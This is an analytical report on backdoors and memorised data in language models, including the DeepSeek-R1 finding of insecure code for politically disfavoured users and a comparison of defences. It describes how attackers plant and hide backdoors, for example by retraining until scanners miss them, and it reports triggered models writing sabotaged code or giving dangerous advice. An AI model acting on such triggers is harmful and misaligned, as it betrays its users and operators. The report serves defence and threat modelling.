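An optimised adversarial input can look like a natural backdoor. It is a string or image pattern that a search algorithm has tuned until it makes a model fail. Chen and colleagues say that a natural trigger reflects a pattern in the training data, whereas an adversarial input need not. This distinction is hard to apply because they also used a search algorithm to find their natural triggers. They describe one of these triggers, "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", as "adversarially crafted", and the word "Choice" does not appear in the training data.

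A stricter test would be to remove the suspected correlation from the data, retrain the model and see whether the trigger still works. Chen and colleagues instead removed the biased word from the trigger. Their test shows that the model relies on the word, but not why. By the stricter standard, "filename" is only a plausible natural trigger. Hughes and colleagues found general jailbreak strings while looking for planted triggers, but these are better described as optimised inputs.

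The other weakness is the glitch token, which results from too little training rather than misleading training. Developers usually choose a model's vocabulary before training, sometimes using different text from the training data. A token that almost never occurs in the training data keeps an embedding close to its random starting value, and the model may respond to it erratically. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that GPT-3 models could not repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token, and produced unrelated words instead. A glitch token may look like an arbitrary planted trigger, but it usually causes erratic output rather than one consistent behaviour. A tester who has the training data can check how often the token occurs in it.

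### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The best-known disputed case concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reports giving R1 and several other models 50 programming tasks. It combined each task with 121 versions of an opening sentence about who the code was for, and sent each resulting prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. CrowdStrike used another language model to judge how secure the code was. This model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also scored.

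R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt described the code as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. In a separate test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group without any working login checks, so anyone could open the page for managing users. The website it built for a football fan club had milder flaws.

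The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the sentence produced 250 responses, so if the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 8.2-percentage-point difference would run from about 1 to 16. CrowdStrike made 120 such comparisons with the baseline, and about six would pass the usual 5% test even if none of the sentences had any effect. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most striking result.

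The control system may also explain part of the increase. An earlier *Washington Post* report on CrowdStrike's research, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group or region named. If both figures come from the same test, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance in samples of this size. CrowdStrike's broader finding about sensitive groups may rest on many more responses, but the company did not publish the rates for each group.

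CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the government's line. R1 may have then learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which could have affected the code it writes. The company compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. It says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

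One result from the earlier report fits this explanation. The highest rate of unsafe code, 42.1%, was for control systems run by the Islamic State. A general link between bad customers and bad code would single out a group that almost every government condemns, but sabotage aimed at Beijing's particular opponents would not obviously do so. The *Post* also mentions that training data about regions such as Tibet could contain poorer code. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* adds that American customers received the most secure code and that DeepSeek had not responded to the findings.

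R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. In some of these, R1 described the group as sensitive in its reasoning and planned the program in detail, but then gave only a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, without the filters of DeepSeek's app, so the refusals came from the model itself. A developer that has to comply with Chinese content rules could well have wanted these refusals and would then have considered their absence a failure of training. Nothing similar suggests that it wanted the insecure code. The same words in a prompt may therefore trigger both an intended behaviour and an unintended one.

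### Tests of other models

No independent team appears to have repeated CrowdStrike's test on R1, but two companies have found related effects in newer models. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government, and in one the number of vulnerabilities rose by 130%. Claude showed no such effect. Booz Allen divided more than 2,800 trials among five models and several tasks and user identities, so many of the individual comparisons must rest on fairly few trials.

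*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) used a more reliable measure of security. The security company Hirundo had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder build the same web service 190 times for each named customer, changing only the customer's name, and then attacked the running programs. Attackers could break into the programs for a US defence contractor 19% more often than those for a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, a flaw that exposed all the stored secrets to anyone with an account was 28% more common.

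Hirundo then edited the weights to remove the model's political alignment, and both gaps disappeared. This is consistent with the insecure code being a side effect of political training, but the same edit might also disable a backdoor that someone had deliberately tied to political topics. Hirundo also promotes the edited model. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that there was no known independent replication by 1 November and that the Qwen team had not responded.

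*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), a larger study, tested a different kind of context by adding details about eight industries, such as nuclear power and health care, to programming requests. Automated tools flagged 14.0% of the programs written from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written from industry prompts, a difference that chance could explain. Ordinary industry context therefore does not seem to make code less secure. However, the study did not test mentions of political groups, and R1, one of the models tested, produced code for only 43% of the prompts.

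Western models also react to political cues. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked four models to rate policies and varied which power supported them. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave the same policy a much lower score when China or Russia supported it than when the United States or the European Union did. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to the training after pretraining, and finds that the bias extends even to invented countries, depending on which language their names sound like. No training example could have mentioned those countries, so the models must have generalised from broader associations. Insecure code is a more serious result than a low score, but a similar process could produce both.

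The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Customers have reason to test for such differences whether or not anyone intended them.

### Evidence about intent

A tester who has found a trigger can look for clues to its origin, but a careful attacker can make most of them misleading. The easiest clue to examine is the trigger itself. A meaningless string that reliably produces one result suggests planting, whereas natural triggers often contain a word with associations in the training data, such as "filename". Those associations may not be obvious. The effect of "tomatoes", for example, might come from the film-review website Rotten Tomatoes. An attacker can make a planted trigger look natural by choosing one that already has suitable associations. In the experiments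 described earlier, the year 2024, a company's name and an angry tone all worked as triggers.

The target behaviour is usually more informative, especially if it benefits one party. A command that downloads a program from a specific address helps whoever controls that address. If the address contains eight random hexadecimal digits, the chance of a model producing them by accident is 1 in 16⁸, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. R1's flaws were of many kinds, all common, and any attacker could exploit them. But someone who wants to avoid suspicion can choose a common programming mistake as the target behaviour, although other attackers can then use it too.

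A planted backdoor also tends to change a model's behaviour sharply. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, the trigger took a model from never complying with harmful requests to almost always doing so. R1's rate of vulnerable code, by contrast, rose from 19% to 27.2%, and with other customers the rate fell between those figures or above them. A broad association would produce gradual changes like this. But an attacker can imitate them by putting the target behaviour in only some of the poisoned examples. Poisoning can also work poorly, as Hu and colleagues found with their low dose.

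If the training data is available, searching it for examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour can provide much stronger evidence. Hundreds of near-identical pages from one new account suggest poisoning, while a correlation spread across thousands of unrelated authors suggests an accident. But attackers can spread their examples over many accounts and vary the wording, or teach the behaviour indirectly, as Bouaziz and colleagues did. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot search it.

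Weight changes can reveal direct tampering, since a large change to just a few neurons, as in Lazarus, is hard to explain as an accident. However, an honest developer may also have edited a few weights to correct an error, and an attacker can avoid this clue by planting the backdoor through fine-tuning.

Provenance, the record of where the data and weights came from and who changed them, can narrow down when a flaw entered. If the original model lacks the trigger but an altered copy from an unknown account has it, the account's owner is a suspect. If several developers' models share the trigger, a common dataset is the more likely source, although someone may have poisoned that dataset. Records can be incomplete or forged, and even accurate ones can miss an attack that happened before they begin, such as when an attacker poisons web pages that a developer later collects.

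### How far a clue should change your mind

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a clue with an initial estimate:

odds of planting after the clue = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if someone planted the flaw, divided by the probability of seeing it if nobody did. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that someone planted a newly discovered trigger, and the tester then finds a clue with a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds of planting rise from 1:99 to 10:99, so the probability is 10/109, or about 9%. Although the clue is clear evidence of planting, an accident is still about ten times as likely.

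A second clue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 50%, but only if the two were independent, and clues about the same model often are not. For example, a politically meaningful trigger and a gradual response can both result from one broad association, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence that the trigger arose by accident.

The starting probability matters as much as the clue. If it were 10% instead of 1%, the first clue would raise it to 53%. Two analysts who agree on every measurement of a Chinese model can therefore disagree about whether it was sabotaged, because they started with different views of the developer.

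A missing clue is less informative when attackers hide the evidence. Suppose a clue appears in 50% of planted cases and 5% of accidental ones. If the tester does not find it, a 1% probability that the trigger was planted falls to 0.5%. If attackers learn to hide the clue so that it appears in only 10% of planted cases, not finding it lowers the probability to just 0.95%.

R1's trigger is meaningful, its effect is gradual and the resulting flaws are varied. These features are at least as likely if the trigger arose by accident as if someone planted it, so the published tests give no good reason to become more suspicious of DeepSeek. They do not clear the company either, because a deliberate attack could look the same. DeepSeek's training data and records would be more useful than further prompting.

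Neural networks can acquire triggers that nobody planted. The word "tomatoes" came to control a classifier this way, and ordinary political training may be enough to make a model write worse code for some customers. In 1994, Landwehr and colleagues considered accidental Trojan horses "hardly likely", which is wrong about triggers in neural networks but still holds for precise behaviour that serves a particular person. None of the natural backdoors described here makes a model contact a stranger's server or run a stranger's program, and it is hard to see how clean data could teach a model to do so.

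## How the distinction changes a threat model

A company that uses a language model has to prepare for flaws before it knows whether the model has any, let alone who caused them, and a threat model helps it do so. Nearly every question in a threat model needs a different answer for backdoors than for memorised data.

| Question | Planted backdoor | Memorised training data |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary? | Whoever planted it, and anyone else who learns the trigger | Anyone who can query the model or obtain its weights, or nobody |
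| What access does the adversary need before release? | Influence over the training data, the training process or the weights | None |
| What access does the adversary need afterwards? | A way to get the trigger into the model's input, unless users supply it by chance | Queries, ideally with some of the text that precedes the secret |
| What does the flaw harm? | Usually integrity | Usually confidentiality, sometimes copyright |
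| Who suffers? | Mainly the model's operator and users | People described in the data, and authors, who may never have used the model |
| Does the harm need an attacker? | Yes to plant the backdoor, but not always to set it off | No |
| Who knows where to look? | The attacker | The developer |

Here, integrity means that a system does what its operator intends, and confidentiality means that only authorised people can obtain its data. A backdoor can harm confidentiality as well as integrity, for example by sending out passwords, so a threat model should record the harm separately from the flaw's origin.

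An attacker has to plant a backdoor before the victim starts using the model, so the defender investigates the model's history. An attacker who wants memorised text can start after release and needs no contact with the developer. That danger lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy of the weights.

A backdoor threatens the company that runs the model, so that company will pay to test for one. But memorised data mostly harms patients, customers or authors, so a company that considers only its own losses will underestimate the risk.

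### Who knows where to look

An attacker who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and can measure the attack success rate before releasing the model. They can also run public scanners on the model and retrain it until the scanners miss the backdoor. The defender has to search for the trigger among more strings than anyone could try. With memorisation, the developer has the advantage because it has the training data.

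An honest developer has less of an advantage over outsiders in finding a backdoor than in finding memorised training data. It can search its data for poisoned examples, but it does not know the trigger either, and anyone with the weights can run the same scanners.

Even for memorised data, the developer has only a partial advantage over attackers. A pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to know which of its passages are secret, and some outsiders know a great deal about a particular record. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks, that attackers can extract more when they already know more. The most dangerous adversary may be a relative or former colleague who knows most of a record and wants to extract the rest.

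### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 records at random from a set of 100,000, tries to extract each one and always fails. If the method could extract 0.1% of the whole set, the chance of 3,000 failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can be 95% confident that the method could extract no more than about 0.1% of the set, but that could still be 100 people's records. Testing all 100,000 records removes the sampling error, so the only remaining doubt is whether a stronger method could extract more.

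A clean result says less about a backdoor. Let r be the share of ordinary prompts that contain the trigger, and s the attack success rate. A tester who tries n ordinary prompts has this chance of seeing the target behaviour at least once:

1 − (1 − rs)ⁿ

If a backdoor's trigger is a year that appears in one prompt in 1,000 and works 90% of the time, testing 3,000 ordinary prompts has a 93% chance of revealing the behaviour. No number of ordinary prompts will reveal it if the trigger is a random string that no user would type.

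Average-case testing, which uses typical prompts, measures the harm a model does by chance. This is useful for both backdoors and memorised data. It can show how often a sleeper agent would respond to a date in a programmer's request, or how often a chatbot copies web text into a tutorial. It cannot show what an attacker could achieve, because attackers choose their prompts.

Developers should look at the worst cases as well as the average rate of leakage. If a model reveals one patient's record out of 100,000, the rate is only 0.001%, but that patient has lost their confidentiality.

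### When the builder is the adversary

A customer who relies on the developer's tests assumes that the developer wants to find the flaws. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues drop this assumption in a University of Waterloo study, *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Their adversary fine-tunes a public model to give biased answers in response to a trigger, then shares it on a site such as Hugging Face. The customers don't know about the trigger and judge the model by a standard benchmark.

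A malicious builder doesn't have to hide the poisoned data, so the researchers poisoned between 5% and 100% of the fine-tuning data. They tried five methods on Meta's Llama 2, with abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI as topics. Planted words triggered some of the backdoors, and the topic itself triggered others. Another language model then scored the answers from 0 (no negativity) to 1 (extremely negative).

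The original model scored 0.13. The most effective method, which used training answers written by GPT-4, raised the score for answers about OpenAI to 0.51 when only 5% of the data was poisoned, and poisoning all the data hardly raised it further. Simple fine-tuning on Llama's own biased answers raised the score to just 0.15 with 5% of the data poisoned, but to 0.58 with all of it poisoned. Attempts to make the model more positive barely worked, probably in part because its answers were already friendly.

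The customers' benchmark, MMLU, gave little protection. The original model scored 46% on this multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and most of the backdoored models scored within five percentage points of that. The most effective method caused no loss on average. Another method reduced the score to 19% in its worst case, so the benchmark might expose only a careless builder. These models are old, and an AI judge scored the bias, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact scores.

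Some definitions of integrity also fail to cover a dishonest builder. Siva Kumar and colleagues define integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify a system, but a model's builder is authorised to modify it. Vassilev and colleagues describe an integrity attack as one that makes a system fail at its intended objectives and serve the attacker's. This covers the Waterloo case if the intended objectives are the customer's.

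If the builder may be dishonest, its statements about memorisation become unreliable too, because it can misdescribe the training data or withhold test results. Customers then need evidence they can check themselves, even if it is less complete than what an honest builder could provide.

### How security frameworks file the two flaws

Many security teams start from a published framework, and its categories influence which flaws they look for. The latest edition of NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., March 2025) lists backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy, data extraction under privacy, and poisoned models under supply-chain attacks. It explicitly excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so it covers an attacker who extracts a patient's address from a model, but not a model that outputs the address without being asked for it.

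MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques, with mitigations. The techniques include "Poison Training Data", "Publish Poisoned Datasets", "Manipulate AI Model" and "AI Supply Chain Compromise", according to AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS*. Listing these steps separately can help investigators reconstruct how an attacker planted a backdoor. ATLAS treats memorisation as a matter of theft, and MITRE (2024) places membership inference under exfiltration through a model's query interface. A team that only works through such a list may never check what its model has memorised.

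OWASP (2026), an open community of security specialists, lists the ten main risks to applications built on language models. SC Media reports that the 2026 edition ranks sensitive information disclosure second, supply-chain risks fourth, and data and model poisoning fifth. The list therefore covers leaks whether or not anyone attacked the system, which is an advantage over NIST and ATLAS. But it uses one entry for leaks that have different causes and need different remedies, such as leaks of memorised text and of badly protected application data.

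The boundary between entries can also be unclear. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the previous edition, includes cases where users unknowingly enter sensitive information that later outputs could expose. Nobody has poisoned the data or the model in such cases, and the leak would fit equally well under disclosure.

The OWASP LLM Top 10 is a poor guide to how common backdoors are. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that three-quarters of the ranking came from a vote among practitioners and the rest from incident data. The data covered 6,639 classifiable incidents in public vulnerability databases, which omit undiscovered backdoors.

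The AI Risk Repository, led by researchers at MIT, covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. One of its classifications records whether a person or an AI caused each risk, whether it was intentional and when it occurs (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines a risk as intentional if it is due to an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected.

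This definition works well for backdoors but less well for memorisation. A developer who has predicted which records a model will memorise expects that outcome without wanting it, so the definition, read literally, would classify the flaw as intentional. A single field also cannot record that an attacker deliberately exploited something the developer stored by accident.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* separates attack methods from impacts such as training-data leakage, but it still starts from attacks. A team can use any of these frameworks if it adds fields to its own records for how the flaw arose and whether the harm needs an attacker.

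### Two systems compared

In one hypothetical example, a software company downloads an open-weight coding agent for its programmers. In another, a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient notes to help staff write letters.

| | Software company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Source code, passwords and keys, customers' systems | Patients' privacy, correct medical information |
| Adversaries | The model's publisher, someone who poisoned its data, an outsider who knows the trigger | An inquisitive employee, someone who knows a patient, the base model's publisher |
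| Entry points | Model files, training data, repositories and web pages the agent reads | Base model, patient notes, fine-tuning software, queries, stored copies of the weights |
| Likely intentional flaws | A backdoor that runs commands or inserts security holes | A base model altered to leak fine-tuning data or give false medical information |
| Likely unintentional flaws | Careless coding, natural triggers, memorised keys or licensed code | Memorised patient details |
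| First tests | Check the files' origin, then run the agent in isolation | Check the base model's origin, then try to extract known patient details |

### The downloaded coding agent

The software company should begin by checking which model it has. If the files are supposed to be the original developer's, the company can confirm this by comparing hashes. If someone else has fine-tuned the model, it can compare the weights with the original weights. It should also scan the files for ordinary malware before loading them.

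Next, the company can run the agent on a separate machine with false passwords and record every command and network connection. The tests should use the company's own repositories and the same software its programmers use, since a backdoor may work in one program but not in another. Testers can vary details that an attacker could predict, such as the date and the company's name. They should also check the generated code for security holes, because the agent is likely to write careless code even if nobody planted a backdoor.

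A clean test result would still leave a considerable risk. Suppose a trigger occurs in one session in 100,000 and works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 sessions has less than a 1% chance of revealing the backdoor. If the programmers run 10,000 sessions a day for 250 working days, it will go off about 22 times a year. Recording the agent's actions in use is therefore more likely to reveal this backdoor than a short test before release.

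The company can do much less about memorisation, because it doesn't have the training data. It can search the agent's output for long matches with public code and for anything that looks like an access key. Copied code deserves attention before the company ships it to customers, but a backdoor is more urgent because the agent can run commands. If the company fine-tunes the agent on its own code, memorisation becomes a higher priority, because the weights may then contain the company's secrets.

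### The model trained on patient notes

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on sensitive notes should give memorisation priority, because the hospital itself is putting that data into the model. But it also has to check the base model before fine-tuning, because an altered one could leak far more of the notes. It can reduce this risk by getting the original files from a developer it trusts and checking their hash.

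Medical misinformation in training data is a separate danger that may need no trigger. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study that simulated an attack on The Pile, an open pretraining corpus. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. Doctors can look for such errors by asking ordinary clinical questions, because no secret phrase is needed to produce them.

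Before fine-tuning, the hospital can set aside a random group of patients for comparison and add canaries that resemble real details. It should also count how many times each private detail occurs, because clinicians often copy text between notes.

After fine-tuning, the hospital can list the names, addresses and phone numbers in the notes and calculate the probability that the model produces each one when given the text before it, then do the same for the patients it set aside. It can use these probabilities to estimate what a particular adversary could obtain. If a detail has a 1% chance of appearing in each reply and an employee can send 200 queries a day, the employee has an 87% chance of obtaining it within a day (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). This assumes the employee knows enough of the note to write the right prompt.

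The hospital also needs to test for leaks that happen without an attacker. It can have the model write several thousand ordinary letters, then search each one for details of patients who were not mentioned in its request.

### Responding to a suspected backdoor

A suspected backdoor calls for an incident investigation even while its origin is uncertain. Suppose an investigation would cost a company $100,000 and would prevent a loss of $5 million if someone had planted the backdoor. The investigation would be worthwhile on average if the probability that someone planted it were above 2%, so the company need not wait until a deliberate backdoor seems more likely than an accident.

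The software company should stop using the agent, keep a copy of the weights and logs, and replace any passwords the agent could have reached. It should then look for unauthorised changes on connected machines and test other models from the same publisher or trained on the same dataset. The publisher may be the culprit or another victim, so the company should also inform the site that hosts the model. If the investigation shows that the trigger arose by accident, there is no culprit to pursue, but the company still needs to repair or replace the model.

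### Responding to memorised data

Memorised data is a defect that may affect many people even though nobody attacked the model. A hospital whose model has memorised patient notes needs to establish whose details the model can reveal, how easily it reveals them, and who has used it. Other models trained on the same notes probably have the same defect. The hospital can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published.

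Investigators may not be able to tell from access logs whether someone exploited the flaw. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify a malicious provider's backdoor as a violation of traditional access rules, but not membership inference or model inversion, in which the attacker only sends queries that the system permits. Investigators therefore have to examine what users asked and received, as well as whether they were allowed to log in.

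Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a personal data breach can be accidental or unlawful, so the duty to report one does not depend on finding a culprit. An organisation must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must generally also tell the people affected if the risk is high. A defect that the hospital finds in its own tests is not necessarily a breach if no unauthorised person has obtained the data.

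The law may still treat the weights as personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant, given the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

Courts have reached different results on copyright. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, holding that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights were reproductions under copyright law. The same month, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the photographs. In June 2025 a Californian judge ruled for Meta in a case brought by Richard Kadrey and other writers, noting that Llama would not produce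 more than 50 words of any of their books. Higher courts can overturn these first-instance decisions, but each court considered what the model stored or could reproduce, so extraction tests can be important evidence in such disputes.

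## Which defences work against which kind of flaw

A developer can clean the training data, change how the model trains, repair the finished weights, or restrict what the deployed model can do. Researchers have designed most of these defences for either memorisation or backdoors and seldom test them on both, so the evidence that a defence works is often much better for one flaw than for the other.

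### Deduplication

Repetition is the main cause of verbatim memorisation, so one remedy is to delete repeated text before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) did this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* with C4, a collection of 360 million web documents in which one 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurs 61,036 times.

They compared two methods. Exact matching finds every run of 50 tokens that occurs in more than one place and deletes the repeats. Near-duplicate matching compares whole documents by the five-word sequences they contain:

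s = number of sequences in both documents ÷ number of sequences in either

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the program computes a short numerical signature for each one and uses these to select pairs for a closer check. If s is the similarity of two documents, the program selects the pair with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, which is 99.5% when s is 0.8 but only 0.04% when s is 0.5. It therefore finds web pages that differ in a few names and dates, and skips pages that only share some phrases.

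The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version of the data and had each model write 100,000 samples without a prompt. With the original data, 1.926% of the tokens written belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens. Deduplication by near-duplicate matching reduced this to 0.189% and by exact matching to 0.138%, and the resulting models predicted new text as well as the one trained on the original data.

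Deduplication helps less with the most repeated text. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues tested the same models and found that exact matching lowered the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data. Neither method helped with passages that had occurred more than about 100 times, probably because some copies escaped deletion. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) also found that deduplication hardly affected the most strongly memorised examples. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found that a coarse form of deduplication only slightly reduced the total amount of extractable text in the Pythia models.

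Near copies explain part of this. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, added 100-token canaries and altered copies of them to the training data of four small models. A copy with ten altered tokens strengthened memorisation 60% to 65% as much as an exact copy. They then searched SlimPajama, a public dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near copies that differed in about a tenth of their tokens. If their effects add up, those near copies contribute as much as 1,800 exact ones, and deleting only the exact copies would leave most of the memorisation in place.

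Deduplication also does nothing about a password that appears once, and it offers little protection against a careful poisoner. It would reduce 250 identical poisoned documents to one, but Wang and colleagues point out that a backdoor needs only one element to repeat across documents. In the gibberish experiment, the documents combined different ordinary text with different random tokens and shared little except the trigger. The trigger is much shorter than 50 tokens and s is close to zero, so both methods should miss these documents.

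### Filtering and provenance

Filtering can catch some of the text that deduplication misses. Borkar and colleagues removed near-duplicates before training their main predictor of memorisation, so it had to learn signs of risk other than duplication. A company could use such a predictor to choose which records to inspect, mask or delete before fine-tuning.

Filters can miss poisoned training data when nothing in the text looks wrong. *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 study by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cites work by Conmy on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Traits such as political censorship passed to the newly trained model even after the researchers had removed the documents that obviously displayed them. These traits need no trigger, but an attacker might hide a backdoor in the same way. Rosser and colleagues report some success in identifying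 a planted trait from the data without labelled examples.

Provenance records help a developer find every model trained on a patient's notes or on a poisoned dataset, and help a user confirm that a downloaded file is the one the developer published, but they do not change what a model learns. Records about data also cannot reveal the Lazarus attack, which edits the weights without any training and so leaves no trace in the training data. Zeng and colleagues recommend auditing weights before deployment, as companies do with program code, and checking every later update. *Watch the Weights* (2025) notes that developers often publish weights without the full training data, which leaves many users unable to inspect it.

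### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Let M be the training algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models:

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

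S might be the set of models that recite a certain phone number. Suppose training without the record would produce such a model one time in a million. With ε = 2, training with the record can produce one at most 7.4 times in a million (since e² ≈ 7.4), plus δ, a tiny allowance for failure.

Developers usually achieve this by changing how the training algorithm updates the weights. The algorithm calculates a separate gradient for each record, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds the gradients together and then adds random noise. The shortening, called clipping, limits each record's influence, and the noise obscures the influence that remains.

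Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025, has a differential privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A "record" in this guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google prompted the model with 50-token prefixes from its training data and detected no memorisation. Training with this guarantee lowered the model's quality, which Google judged comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2.

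The guarantee weakens very quickly when several records change together. Applying the inequality once for each of k records gives:

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(kε) × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

For 250 records, an ε of 2 becomes 500, and e⁵⁰⁰ is about 10²¹⁷. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out. With VaultGemma's values, the term containing δ alone exceeds 1 for 13 or more records. The 250 poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment would fill about 410 of VaultGemma's sequences, so formal protection against memorising one sequence does not cover that attack.

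The calculation does not depend on intent, so a phone number that appears in 250 sequences has no more formal protection than the poison. A hospital can fix this by treating all of one patient's notes as a single record, but it would then need more noise to reach the same ε.

An attack can fail even when ε is too large to guarantee any protection, because ε describes the worst case. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues measured a canary's exposure at 31 bits after ordinary training. After training with clipping and a little noise, it was about 3 bits, even at an ε of one billion, which guarantees nothing. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that clipping and noise also made small classifiers harder to poison, even at settings without a meaningful privacy guarantee.

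Clipping may also weaken a backdoor in a language model, since surprising text produces large gradients. But nobody appears to have tried the 250-document attack on a language model pretrained with differential privacy.

### Changing what fine-tuning can learn

Other changes to training can affect the two flaws differently. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried a penalty that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. In their model of number sequences, it cut memorisation of the noise to 0.05% but left the backdoor at 99.81%, probably because the noise consisted of small irregularities, which the penalty discourages, while the backdoor was a consistent rule. A second method, which reserves some weights for individual examples and drops them after training, removed nearly all of both but reduced the model's accuracy from 97% to about 40%.

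Concept ablation fine-tuning is meant for developers who fine-tune a model on data that may be poisoned. Mahmoud and colleagues applied it to backdoors in June 2026, using internal features they had found that several backdoors share. The method blocks these features during fine-tuning, so the model cannot easily learn a backdoor that relies on them. The developer does not need to know the trigger or which examples are poisoned.

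In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, a jailbreak backdoor succeeded 95% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.03% of the time with the method. The researchers had used that backdoor to find the features, so their results on other backdoors are a fairer test. The success rate fell from 89% to 2.02% for a backdoor that made the model give dangerous advice to users in one country, and from 100% to 8.57% for one that made it misjudge sentiment.

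The method did not always work. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the success rate of the backdoor tied to a country fell only from 32.32% to 29.20%, and backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests were generally harder to suppress. The method acts during fine-tuning, so these results do not show that it can remove a backdoor already in a downloaded model. It was not tested against attackers who know about it, or on memorised text.

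### Unlearning and further training

Unlearning needs a description of what to remove. A developer can supply a memorised passage, but usually does not know a backdoor's trigger.

Unlearning often fails on backdoors even when the target is known. Sakarvadia and colleagues gave eleven unlearning methods the sequences to remove. In their small language model, all eleven reduced memorised noise to less than 1.5%, but ten left the backdoor working at least 93.5% of the time. The exception, BalancedSubnet, removed both flaws. It searches for weights that the model needs for the unwanted sequences but not for other text, and switches them off. Removing the noise hardly affected the model, but removing the backdoor raised its perplexity on ordinary text from 63 to 72.

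Continuing to train on unaltered data removed both flaws from the same language model and improved its perplexity. This took about an hour, whereas most of the unlearning methods removed the noise in less than two minutes. The result does not hold reliably for larger models, since clean training removed some of the backdoors described earlier and left others almost intact.

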